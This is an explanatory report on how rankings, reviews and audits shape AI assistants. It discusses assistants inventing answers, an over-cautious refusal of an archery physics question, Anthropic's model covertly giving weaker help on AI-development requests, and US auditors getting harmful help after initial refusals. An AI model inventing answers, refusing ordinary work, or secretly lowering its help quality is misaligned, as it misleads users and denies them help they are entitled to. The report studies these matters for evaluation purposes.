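Changing the marking scheme won't help much if the judges are people who prefer a guess. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this preference with 599 Americans in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each person read an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Equal numbers of the replies were correct and invented. Depending on the group, the system also declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, with or without a reason. The researchers call these replies refusals, but this report counts them as abstentions because the system declined for lack of reliable information, not on safety grounds.

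Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with invented ones, and least satisfied with abstentions. They could partly tell correct answers from invented ones, rating the invented ones about 0.8 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were also about 0.75 points less satisfied with the invented answers. But satisfaction with answers of either kind was on average 1.9 points higher than with abstentions, so getting an answer mattered more to participants than getting a correct one. Votes on Arena are consistent with this, since technical refusals did badly there too.

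Giving a reason clearly helped only when abstentions were rare. When the system declined two questions, explaining that it had found too little information or conflicting information raised satisfaction with those replies from 1.23 to 1.91. When it declined four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. All four ratings are poor on a scale of 1 to 5.

The same people were more forgiving of abstention when they rated the system as a whole after all 18 questions. Their overall ratings for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness did not differ detectably between the groups. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated a system that never abstained about 0.4 points higher, and they were also worse at telling invented answers from correct ones. Comparisons in which people vote on each answer will therefore probably penalize abstention more than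 those in which people rate the system at the end of a session.

The experiment was unfair to abstention in one respect. A good assistant abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, so the answers it gives are more reliable. In this study, abstentions replaced correct and invented answers in equal numbers, so half of the remaining answers were still false. Participants rightly didn't rate those answers as more accurate. They also didn't ask their own questions or act on the replies. Someone who had lost money on an invented savings rate might rate "I don't know" more highly.

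### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

AI assistants can repeat more false claims when they start answering everything. In August 2024, ten leading AI tools gave no answer to 31% of prompts about false claims in the news and repeated the claim in response to 18%. A year later, they answered every prompt and repeated the claim 35% of the time, according to NewsGuard's audit report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

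How bad this looks depends on the scoring rule. If the remaining answers all avoided the false claim, their share rose from 51% to 65%, and a test that counted only right answers would have shown a 14-point improvement. With a penalty of one point per error, the score would have fallen from 33 to 30, and with a penalty of three, from −3 to −40.

The tools gained live web search during that year, and NewsGuard itself links the change to search, so competition for users who dislike being turned away is not the only possible explanation. A chatbot without search has good reason to decline a question about events after its training data ends, while one with search can nearly always find something to summarise, including pages that Russian disinformation operations planted for that purpose. Companies may have added search partly to attract users, but they would have had reason to add it anyway,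 because it lets an assistant correctly answer many questions that it couldn't answer before. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could give the same model the same prompts with search on and off. If the model still answered everything without search, something other than search would have to explain its confidence.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% across 11 chatbots for January 2026. The drop from 35% is weak evidence of progress because the audit used only ten false claims. If each claim counted equally, a single claim that every chatbot repeated as true would add ten points to the rate.

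An assistant with web access doesn't necessarily repeat what it finds. In NPR's propaganda test of July 2026, all six chatbots had web access and still passed about three-quarters of the time. The other quarter includes both complete failures and "muddled" answers, which were partly right. When NPR counted only failures to challenge the propaganda at all, the chatbots did better than the first page of ordinary search results.

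Good answers in that test often neither guessed nor abstained. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT reported that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. A marking scheme with only "right", "wrong" and "don't know" can't properly classify an answer like this, which tells the user how far to trust the figure. Citations are a less reliable guide. NPR mentions research from Washington University in St. Louis that found cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

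The NPR and NewsGuard results don't form a trend, because the tests used different false claims, chatbots and marking methods. The age of a claim may matter too. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools get facts wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That mix of sources is likely in the first days of a rumour. Some of NPR's false stories were seven months old at the time of the test, long enough for fact-checkers to have addressed them.

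### Asking the same question every day

Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks and published its first results in October 2026. Its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Unlike most of the benchmarks above, the transparency criterion includes credit for communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limits.

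Full Fact found that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Such an answer might pass a simple accuracy test because the rule exists, but it could mislead a reader in Scotland about their rights. Full Fact also found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

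Asking an assistant the same question every day gives an outsider a rough measure of how sure it ought to sound. Suppose it gives one answer on 50 days out of 70 and a contradictory one on the other 20, although the facts haven't changed. It is wrong on at least 20 days, and it should have expressed some doubt on all 70. The two-answer check in the *Nature* experiment uses the same idea within a single conversation. Neither method catches an assistant that makes the same mistake every time, so an evaluator still needs to know the right answer. The evaluator also needs to keep that answer up to date, because an assistant that changes its answer on the day a benefit rate changes may be giving the best answer in the test.

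### Can a model tell what it knows?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better scoring cannot stop language models from making things up. A model produces plausible continuations of text, and its internal probabilities reflect how well a phrase fits patterns in its training data, not whether the phrase is true. In their view, a model has no sense of what it knows, so rewarding abstention would only teach it to produce "I don't know" where similar text suggests it. They favour an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that such a program abstained perfectly in their own experiments.

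The *Nature* results show that models have some information about which of their answers are wrong. Without it, abstaining would remove right and wrong answers in proportion. The two-answer check removed 37 percentage points of GPT-5's answers. If it had removed them blindly, about 20 of those points would have been right answers, but only 7 were. The check ran the same model again and used no outside source of facts. Similarly, GPT-5-mini was right in 22% of its answers when told to answer everything, and in 43% when it could choose which questions to answer.

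A scoring rule needs only some signal that correlates with being right. These models have one, even if it is perhaps still pattern-matching and not knowledge, as Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that inventions aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It adds that no model will ever reach 100% accuracy, even with search, because some questions have no available answer. Abstention will therefore remain useful however capable models become.

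The objection is stronger when it concerns the quality of the signal. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure, and current models fall well short of that. In the *Nature* experiment, all four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, so they did respond to the stakes. But without the two-answer check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, and they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Ravikumar also cites AbstentionBench, a benchmark on which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, although that figure comes from only two pairs of models.

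Penalties for errors can therefore reduce made-up answers but are unlikely to eliminate them. They also work whichever explanation of the cause is right. If an outside fact-checker works better than training, a company that adds one will have an assistant that makes fewer errors and scores higher when errors are penalized. Under accuracy scoring, the company would gain nothing when the checker blocked a false answer and would lose points when it blocked a true one by mistake.

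### Adding questions that have no answer

A simpler way to test for guessing is to include some questions that the assistant can't answer. Ravikumar's example is to ask for the current time in a named village when the assistant has no clock or web access. For an assistant that can search, a reviewer could ask for the interest rate on a savings account that doesn't exist, or for the verdict in a trial that hasn't finished. The assistant earns the point by saying that it can't answer. The test also needs answerable questions with similar wording, because otherwise an assistant could win by declining every question.

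A reviewer can test whether judges reward confident guessing by showing them two replies of equal length to the same question. One is fluent but false, while the other says what the assistant couldn't establish and where the user might find the answer. The judges rate both replies, then learn the facts and rate them again. If the false reply wins the first round and loses the second, the judges have been rewarding guesses they couldn't check. If it wins both times, telling the judges the facts won't be enough, and the reviewer will have to score accuracy separately.

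## Tracing a company's decision back to reviews and rankings

An evaluator can show that a comparison rewards flattery or guessing without learning whether any company responds to the reward. Outsiders usually see some critical coverage and then, weeks or months later, a changed assistant, and it is easy to assume that one led to the other. Sorting the evidence into four grades makes it harder to claim too much:

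1. **Mention.** Someone at the company cites a ranking, review or complaint.
2. **Action.** The company changes something that shapes the assistant's answers, such as a training signal, a standing instruction or a safeguard.
3. **Measured change.** Tests before and after show that the assistant behaves differently.
4. **Cause.** The change would not have happened, or would have come later, without the ranking or the coverage.

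A case doesn't have to pass through these grades in order. A company may change a safeguard the day after an outcry and never publish a measurement, or it may publish careful measurements of a change it had already been planning for a year. Meta took action when it tuned an experimental version of Llama 4 for Arena's voters, but it released a different model to the public.

Companies often mention reviews and rankings, but a mention alone does little to prove that one influenced a decision. On 29 October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, celebrated Gemini 4 Carbon reaching the top of an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to Newton (2026), in *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common*, Google was then offering the model only to people who defend computer systems. The ranking therefore could not have helped an ordinary user choose an assistant.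 Hassabis evidently cares about the index, but his celebration doesn't show that Google changed anything to climb it.

### The "code red" memo

On 1 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent employees a memo declaring a "code red". The memo is not public, so outsiders know of it through journalists who saw it or spoke to people who had. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) cites a report by The Information that Altman wanted more resources for ChatGPT and would delay other projects, including advertising. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares 'code red'* (2025), which also draws on the Wall Street Journal, lists the goals as making ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personalised and able to answer a wider range of questions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which had its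 own sources, reported that Altman didn't specify exactly which fixes should take priority.

The passages most relevant to rankings come from a later Journal article. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann quotes Altman saying that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena" and calling for "better use of user signals", which are data from ordinary use, such as thumbs-up clicks and return visits.

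Commentators made two claims that are not in the reported text of the memo. Tangermann wrote that OpenAI was pursuing engagement "even if that means making its models more sycophantic", and Built In, a technology site, concluded that OpenAI had put speed and reliability ahead of safety. Tangermann's worry is reasonable, because a training signal based on users' clicks had contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update seven months earlier. But user signals also include complaints about false answers, and OpenAI later used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors to measure how often a new model made things up. "Better use" of user signals could therefore mean more flattery, fewer errors or both.

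It is also uncertain whether Altman asked for fewer refusals. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk lists "fewer unnecessary refusals" among OpenAI's priorities, which would fit SiliconANGLE's phrase "wider range of questions". But the newsletter's wording is a paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of what the private memo said.

The memo is an unusually strong mention of a ranking, because OpenAI's chief executive named a particular leaderboard as a target for his staff. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI acted on the ranking. A call to use certain data better doesn't show that OpenAI gave that data more weight in training, or how ChatGPT was affected.

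OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks of the code red memo, which put the company back on top of many benchmarks. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, denied that the code red had directly determined the timing. She said GPT-5.2 had been in development for months, but the extra resources and focus had helped the launch. Simo had a reason to play down any panic, but companies don't normally plan and train a flagship model in two weeks, so most of the work must have come before the memo.

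The reports also don't show that Altman would have acted differently if Arena had not existed. Kahn and colleagues describe several other pressures on OpenAI. The Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the third-quarter results. Visits to Gemini's website rose by about 170 million in November, or 14.3%, to 1.351 billion. Visits to ChatGPT's site fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.844 billion in November. The two changes are similar in size, but they don't show that people switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

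A rival's rise in the rankings and a company's loss of users can also have the same cause. Google's new Gemini 3 was a good model, so it could both climb leaderboards and attract ChatGPT's users. Altman may have treated the leaderboard as an early sign of lost business, not as a prize in itself. OpenAI had also declared a "code red" before. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen explains that OpenAI declares one when it wants staff to focus on one topic.

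### GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer refusals and weaker safety results

In March 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, with one it promoted as more accurate and less "cringe". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes user complaints that the old model refused questions it could safely answer, lectured them, and made assumptions about their feelings.

One example is a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of why it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, then offered general physics and fictional examples. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed at once and asked for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and the distance. Most people would probably call the old answer over-cautious, since archery is a sport and the formulas are in any physics textbook. OpenAI gives this example in its discussion of refusals but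 provides no figure for how much less often the new model refuses.

It does give figures for invented facts. On questions about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects, the rate of such errors fell by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it fell by 22.5% with web search and 9.6% without. These are relative reductions, so if 10 in every 100 answers had contained an invention before, a cut of 26.8% would leave about 7. The results from flagged conversations may overstate the improvement, because people flagged them when an earlier model got something wrong. A new model that made different mistakes but was no more accurate overall would look better on those conversations.

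The safety results moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, compares GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.2 Instant on deliberately difficult conversations and on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant compared with GPT-5.2 Instant |
|---|---|
| Avoiding disallowed content, on average | Worse, though better than GPT-5.1 Instant |
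| Disallowed sexual content | Worse, and also worse than GPT-5.1 Instant |
| Self-harm | Worse, both on fixed test conversations and in long simulated ones |
| Graphic violence and violent wrongdoing | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
| Other disallowed content | Level or better |
| HealthBench | 54.1%, down from 55.4% |
| Health: asking for important missing information | 4.4% better |
| Health: hedging when the answer is truly uncertain | 4.0% better |
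| Health: asking for context before sending the user to a professional | 10.1% worse |
| Health: accuracy where local healthcare may matter | 5.5% worse |

The safety scores fell, but the table doesn't show that fewer refusals caused the drop, because OpenAI released many changes together. The new model also hedged better on uncertain health questions even though OpenAI had cut needless caveats, so a model can apparently lose unhelpful warnings while gaining helpful ones. To find out whether the same change reduced both needless refusals and self-harm scores, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the model that differ only in that change.

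OpenAI also tested the model on live users and saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because such failures may be rare. If the failure rate had risen from 10 to 13 in every 10,000 relevant conversations, a live test with 10,000 of them for each model could easily miss that 30% increase, since a difference of three failures often arises by chance. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

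In this case, there is good evidence that both errors and safety changed measurably, but the evidence on cause suggests that users influenced the changes more than rankings did. OpenAI credits user feedback and describes the faults as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks". Judging by votes on older models, a typical refusal rate lowers a model's Arena rank by only a place or two, which is a weak reason to rework ChatGPT's manner. Reviewers may have drawn more attention to the complaints, and the December memo may have given the work priority, but no public document connects either to a particular change in the model.

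The press reported the livelier assistant's setbacks as well as its improvements. VentureBeat covered the setbacks on sexual content and self-harm in the same article as the accuracy gains, and The Decoder mentioned the lower safety and health results. A reader of either could have learned that fewer refusals came with worse results on safety. A company that publishes such results risks a little bad publicity, which is one reason to give it credit.

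### Claude Fable 5: a safeguard becomes visible

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the model's 319-page system card, the company disclosed that it would limit its help with some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Someone building an AI system could have received weaker help and blamed their own work. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how researchers and other users objected online.

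Anthropic backed down the next day. It said it would visibly switch flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give developers using its programming interface a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said.

The timing is good evidence that the outcry caused the change. Subscriber losses, lawsuits and new regulations rarely change a company's policy within a day, and Anthropic conceded the point its critics had raised. Anthropic might eventually have made the safeguard visible anyway, but the outcry at least brought the change forward. But reviews and rankings had little to do with it. The objections came from people who had read the system card, and many were the kind of specialists who also buy Anthropic's products.

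Anthropic kept the restriction despite the pressure, saying that its terms forbid using its models to build competing AI systems and that it didn't want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

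The safeguard may also have become stricter. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it to find out what triggers it. An invisible one can target a narrower set of requests, with very few false alarms. If Anthropic had to widen the safeguard when it made it visible, more harmless requests would now go to the weaker model. Suppose both versions catch 18 of 20 forbidden requests, but the invisible one also caught 2 harmless requests and the visible one catches 10. Users would know more about how their requests were handled, but more of them would get worse help. Anthropic's statements include no before-and-after figures, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

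The case therefore provides strong evidence that criticism changed Anthropic's openness, but no evidence that it made the model less strict. It also shows a risk in punishing disclosure. Critics learned about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the system card. If other companies mainly learn that candour brings bad publicity, they may disclose less.

### A model of companies competing on a leaderboard

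Two economic papers from late 2026 examine the incentives behind such decisions. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, ask whether competition makes AI models alike. In their model each company divides its spending among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, and wants to win as many comparisons with rivals as it can. With two companies, the payoff to one of them is

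Σ wₖ × σ(θₖ − θ′ₖ) − cost.

Here θₖ is the company's level in capability *k*, θ′ₖ is its rival's, and wₖ is the weight of that capability in the overall comparison. The function σ turns the gap between the two levels into a chance of winning, as Arena's formula does.

Raman and colleagues give an example in which companies specialise. Two capabilities, say mathematics and writing, each have a weight of one half. One company gets four times as much from spending on mathematics as from spending on writing, and the reverse is true for the other company. Spending has diminishing returns, and each unit costs 1/18 on the same scale as the win rate. In equilibrium, each company spends one unit on its strength and nothing on its weakness. Its level in its strong subject is then ln 2, or about 0.69, while its rival's is zero, so it wins two-thirds of comparisons in that subject and one-third in the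 other.

Neither company gains by changing course. A little more spending on its strength would bring

½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18

per unit, where 2/9 is how fast the chance of winning rises at that gap and the last ½ reflects diminishing returns. That only just covers the cost. Spending on its weakness would bring ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36, half the cost. Each company wins half its comparisons overall, exactly as it would have if neither had spent anything, although users now have better models to choose from.

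If we add safety as a third category with a weight of zero, spending on it wins no comparisons and still costs 1/18 per unit, so neither company would spend anything on it. The companies in this example would neglect safety even if they didn't dislike it, because they want only to win comparisons. Real companies have other reasons to care about safety. The model also excludes negative weights, so it can't represent a leaderboard on which voters penalise a company for a justified refusal. Raman and colleagues suggest that evaluators could influence companies by changing the weights, but this would help only if evaluators could measure safety well enough to give it a weight.

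The researchers then looked at Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026. When a company lagged 10 points further behind the leader in a category, its next release improved by 4.8 points more in that category. This held for 10 of the 12 companies with enough releases to analyse. Luck could explain some of this, since a company with an unluckily low score will tend to score higher next time, but the researchers' checks suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, but companies kept some of their strengths. Google and Meta, for example, did relatively well in creative writing and less well in coding and mathematics.

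Raman and colleagues measured these changes but, as they acknowledge, have no evidence of what caused them. A company may improve most where it lags because gains are easier there, or because customers complain about its weak points. The analysis covers eight categories, but not safety, so it can't show whether companies give up safety to catch up elsewhere.

### A model in which business customers pay for accidents

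*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a different source of pressure. In it, one company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which use it to serve their own customers. A travel agency, for example, might use the model to answer questions about cancellations. If the model gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the fine or the damage to its reputation. Both the supplier and the agency can reduce such accidents by collecting more safety data and training the model on it.

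Each firm weighs the cost of accidents against the cost of preventing them. Leaving out terms that don't affect the choice, it minimises

Ab/(k + s)^β + λk,

where *k* is the firm's own safety data and *s* is the useful part of the supplier's. Ab is how much accidents would cost the firm, β is how quickly more data reduces them, and λ is the price of a unit of data. With Ab at 10,000 and both β and λ at 1, the firm wants 100 units in total, because 10,000/100 + 100 is the lowest sum it can reach. If the supplier provides the equivalent of 40 units, the firm adds only 60. A regulator who quadrupled the cost of accidents would raise the total to 200.

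Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. The supplier may spend too little, because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose extra safety training costs the supplier 6 and saves each of five firms 2. The training is worthwhile overall because it saves 10, but if the supplier can recover only half of that through higher fees, it loses 1. A minimum safety standard would raise safety investment in Tsoy's model, although a very strict one might drive the supplier out of the market.

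Press coverage that tells customers which firm had an accident could have the same effect as a fine, but only if reviewers look for accidents and the coverage hurts a firm that could do something about them. The model fits a business customer better than a ChatGPT subscriber who takes bad advice, never learns that it was bad, and renews.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The main analysis has a single supplier, so it can't show how OpenAI would respond to losing customers to Google. Tsoy also assumes that safety training doesn't make the model less useful, which removes the conflict between refusing and pleasing users. Tsoy's measure of market welfare doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

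### Weighing the other causes

Competition for business customers is a serious alternative explanation for much of what OpenAI did. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen to 27%, against 40% for Anthropic. OpenAI disputed the figures, noting that Menlo had invested in Anthropic. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, was open about the importance of these customers when he discussed the code red on stage.

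By August 2026 OpenAI was changing direction even though its models led rankings. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Time magazine cover story, reports that those models had not become good enough products for developers and businesses. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, while OpenAI's was about $40 billion. OpenAI cut back its video and browser projects and moved people and computing power to its coding product, Codex. It would have had less reason to do this if it cared mainly about leaderboards. The same article describes a safety decision with a different cause. After a "jailbreak" involving its AI agents, OpenAI paused the training of stronger models and made the release of its next one depend on new safeguards.

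Lawsuits and regulators probably influence safety choices most when the concern is harm to vulnerable users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and in September the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about how their chatbots affect children. OpenAI reported that an update that October raised the share of acceptable answers in difficult test conversations from 27% to 93% on mental health, and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance, which concerns unhealthy attachment to the assistant. An attempt to please leaderboard voters is unlikely to explain these gains. But the lawsuit was also front-page news, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of legal risk from that of bad publicity.

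Politics can push a company towards or away from restrictions. Anthropic gave national security as one reason for keeping Fable 5's restriction. Earlier in 2026, it had refused Pentagon terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which limited its sales to defence contractors. It is hard to explain with a single theory why Anthropic accepted a commercial loss over one safety policy but changed another within a day of online criticism.

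### Records and experiments that could separate them

Dated internal records would be the most direct evidence. If engineers began reducing GPT-5.3 Instant's refusals before critics complained about them, coverage can't have prompted the work, though it may have sped it up. Outsiders could learn even more from the list of candidate models and the results of the A/B tests that OpenAI runs before a launch. Suppose one candidate scored 95% on self-harm safety tests and users preferred it to the old model 52% of the time, while another scored 91% and users preferred it 55% of the time. If managers chose the second, they traded safety for approval. Their written reasons might show whether they were thinking about Arena, cancelled subscriptions or a large business contract. A court could order a company to hand over such records in a lawsuit, and a regulator with the right powers could ask for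 them.

Outsiders can learn something from changes that affect only one kind of pressure:

- Arena's search ranking, unlike its main one, had no style correction by default in August 2025. If companies build for rankings, their chat models should have become terser over time compared with their search models. If ordinary users' complaints about padding matter more, both should have changed.
- Reviewers mostly test consumer apps, while business customers often use the programming interface. If a company loosens its safeguards only in the app, reviews or subscribers are the likelier cause.
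- A lawsuit or a new law usually applies in one country, but a review on the web reaches readers everywhere. A change in one country alone therefore suggests a legal cause.

Each comparison has a weakness. For instance, search answers differ from chat answers in other ways, and a company may find it simpler to change every version of its product at once.

A publisher could run a cleaner test by deciding at random which of its findings to print. An auditor might write 200 harmless requests on 40 subjects and find that an assistant refuses 30% of them. It publishes the results for 20 subjects chosen at random, and keeps the other 20 to itself. Two months later it repeats the test with newly worded requests on all 40. If refusals have fallen to 12% on the published subjects and 22% on the unpublished ones, the assistant has improved by 8 points without publicity and by a further 10 points with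 it:

(30 − 12) − (30 − 22) = 10.

New wording matters because a company could otherwise fix only the printed requests, as Microsoft may have done with Bing. If the article led the company to improve its handling of every subject, the unpublished half would benefit too, and the estimate would be too low. The auditor should also include dangerous requests on each subject, to check whether the company has simply begun to refuse less. An auditor who finds a fault that could get someone killed should report it to the company at once and leave that subject out of the experiment.

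## Scoring safety so that consumers can use it

Buying guides and vote leaderboards leave much of safety untested. Safety scores can fill this gap. They are numbers or grades meant to let outsiders compare how safely assistants behave, and several organisations now publish them. Some grade a model's answers to dangerous requests, some grade an app as a child would experience it, and some grade a company's policies, so the same company can score well on one list and poorly on another.

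### A safety ranking from a firm that ranks capability

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, whose capability index AI companies already watch, launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents the index as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four evaluations taken from public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and the over-refusal test OR-Bench) with a fifth that the firm wrote to test whether a model keeps refusing when a user tries common tricks to get around its safeguards.

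For each type of harm, the index uses both harmful and harmless requests. For example, a user might ask for help getting into a stranger's email account or getting back into their own. A model that refused all questions about passwords would get full marks on the first request and none on the second.

The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, in areas such as child safety, self-harm, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. This makes the scoring less contentious, but most people never send such requests. The firm left out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias, or depends heavily on context, such as privacy. Sycophancy and deception are also planned for later versions, so the index doesn't yet measure whether an assistant would endorse a user's plan to stop taking an antidepressant suddenly. Testers could score sycophancy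 with little judgement by presenting both sides of the same quarrel to the assistant as the user's own and checking whether it agrees with each.

Nvidia and Microsoft helped to draw up the list of risks, with support from two dozen other organisations, including the security firm CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. These partners identified the harms that concerned them most. They know a lot about attacks on businesses, so it makes sense to consult them, but a parent or a patient might have chosen different harms. Some of the partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also make models. A partner that helps to choose the harms could influence which models look safe without changing any scores.

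Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' programming interfaces and runs open-weight models without any safety filter, because a determined attacker could do the same. This is sensible for measuring misuse but may mislead consumers, since someone who uses an open-weight model through a well-filtered app is safer than the model's score suggests. A refusal score also covers only part of safety. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that US government auditors obtained harmful help from four leading assistants that had at first refused.

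### How a weight picks the winner

The Safety Index combines its two measures with a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusing harmful requests more weight than answering harmless ones. The simplest mean of this kind is

score = *w* × *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *R* is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses, *H* is the percentage of harmless ones it answers, and *w* is the weight on refusals. With invented figures for two models, the choice of *w* decides which one is "safer".

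| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score, *w* = 2/3 | Score, *w* = 1/2 | Score, *w* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 90.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Model B | 80% | 97% | 85.7 | 88.5 | 91.3 |

Model A is 15 points better on harmful requests and 17 points worse on harmless ones, so it wins only if *w* is above 17/(15 + 17), or about 53%. A publisher who sees the results before choosing *w* could make either model win and defend the weight as reasonable.

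A weight is easier to debate when it is expressed as the number of needless refusals that lower the score as much as one harmful answer. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests on sensitive subjects, 100 of them harmful. Answering one harmful request lowers *R* by one percentage point, while refusing one harmless request lowers *H* by a ninth of a point. With two-thirds of the weight on *R*, one harmful answer lowers the score as much as 18 needless refusals. With one-third, the number is 4.5. A school might think 18 is too low, while a hospital pharmacy that often has to look up maximum doses elsewhere after a refusal might think it is too high.

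The kind of mean also affects the scores. Under the formula above, with *w* at two-thirds, a model that refuses everything scores 66.7, the same as one that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones. A weighted harmonic mean, 1/(*w*/*R* + (1 − *w*)/*H*), gives the first model zero and the second 66.3. It hardly changes the scores of A and B, which do reasonably well on both measures.

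Some publishers let readers change how safety scores are calculated. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an online dashboard that grades 18 models on four risks singled out in European rules: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The researchers gave the models 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, each in four altered forms and one longer made-up scenario, and graded the responses. Readers can choose between a model's average over the five versions and its worst result on each item.

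Scoring each item by its worst result instead of its average lowered scores by 14 to 37 points. A model that behaves safely in four of an item's five versions gets 80% under average scoring and 0% under worst-case scoring. The worst-case score is a better guide to what a persistent attacker will get, while the average is closer to the experience of someone who asks once.

A second control on the dashboard adjusts the safety score for capability. Emmerson and colleagues calculate the adjusted score as *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *s* is the model's safety score, *c* is its capability score, and *w* is the weight given to capability. A strong model with *s* at 80 and *c* at 60 leads a weak one with *s* at 60 and *c* at 20 by 80 to 60 when *w* is 0, but trails it by about 57 to 69 when *w* is one half. This makes some sense for weapons, because a weak model that agrees to help an attacker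 may not be able to. For medical advice, the adjustment goes in the wrong direction, because a less capable model is likely to make more mistakes.

Even the direction of the scale varies between indexes. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, averages six tests of hazardous behaviour into a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Someone used to indexes where higher is better could mistake the riskiest models for the safest.

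### Grading a product as a child meets it

In July 2026, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, gave the AI features of Google Search its lowest rating, "unacceptable risk". Its assessment, *Google Search* (2026), covers the AI Overview summaries and AI Mode, a chatbot inside the search page. Researchers set up accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old with Google's child filter on, and ran more than 2,600 test interactions between 19 May and 1 July. The tests covered mental health, homework, recent news, historical facts, bias, faked images and voices, and whether answers suited a child's age.

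The most important result is how often each feature directed young people in trouble to help. For each feature, the researchers identified 214 prompts in which a user disclosed a crisis or dangerous symptoms clearly enough to need a hotline or a medical referral. AI Overview provided one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77%. Common Sense Media requires 95%, which it calls a minimum. With 214 prompts, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so chance does not explain either shortfall. AI Mode did much better on suicidal thoughts, providing a hotline or referral in 96% of cases, which led the researchers to suggest that Google already has safer technology it could use.

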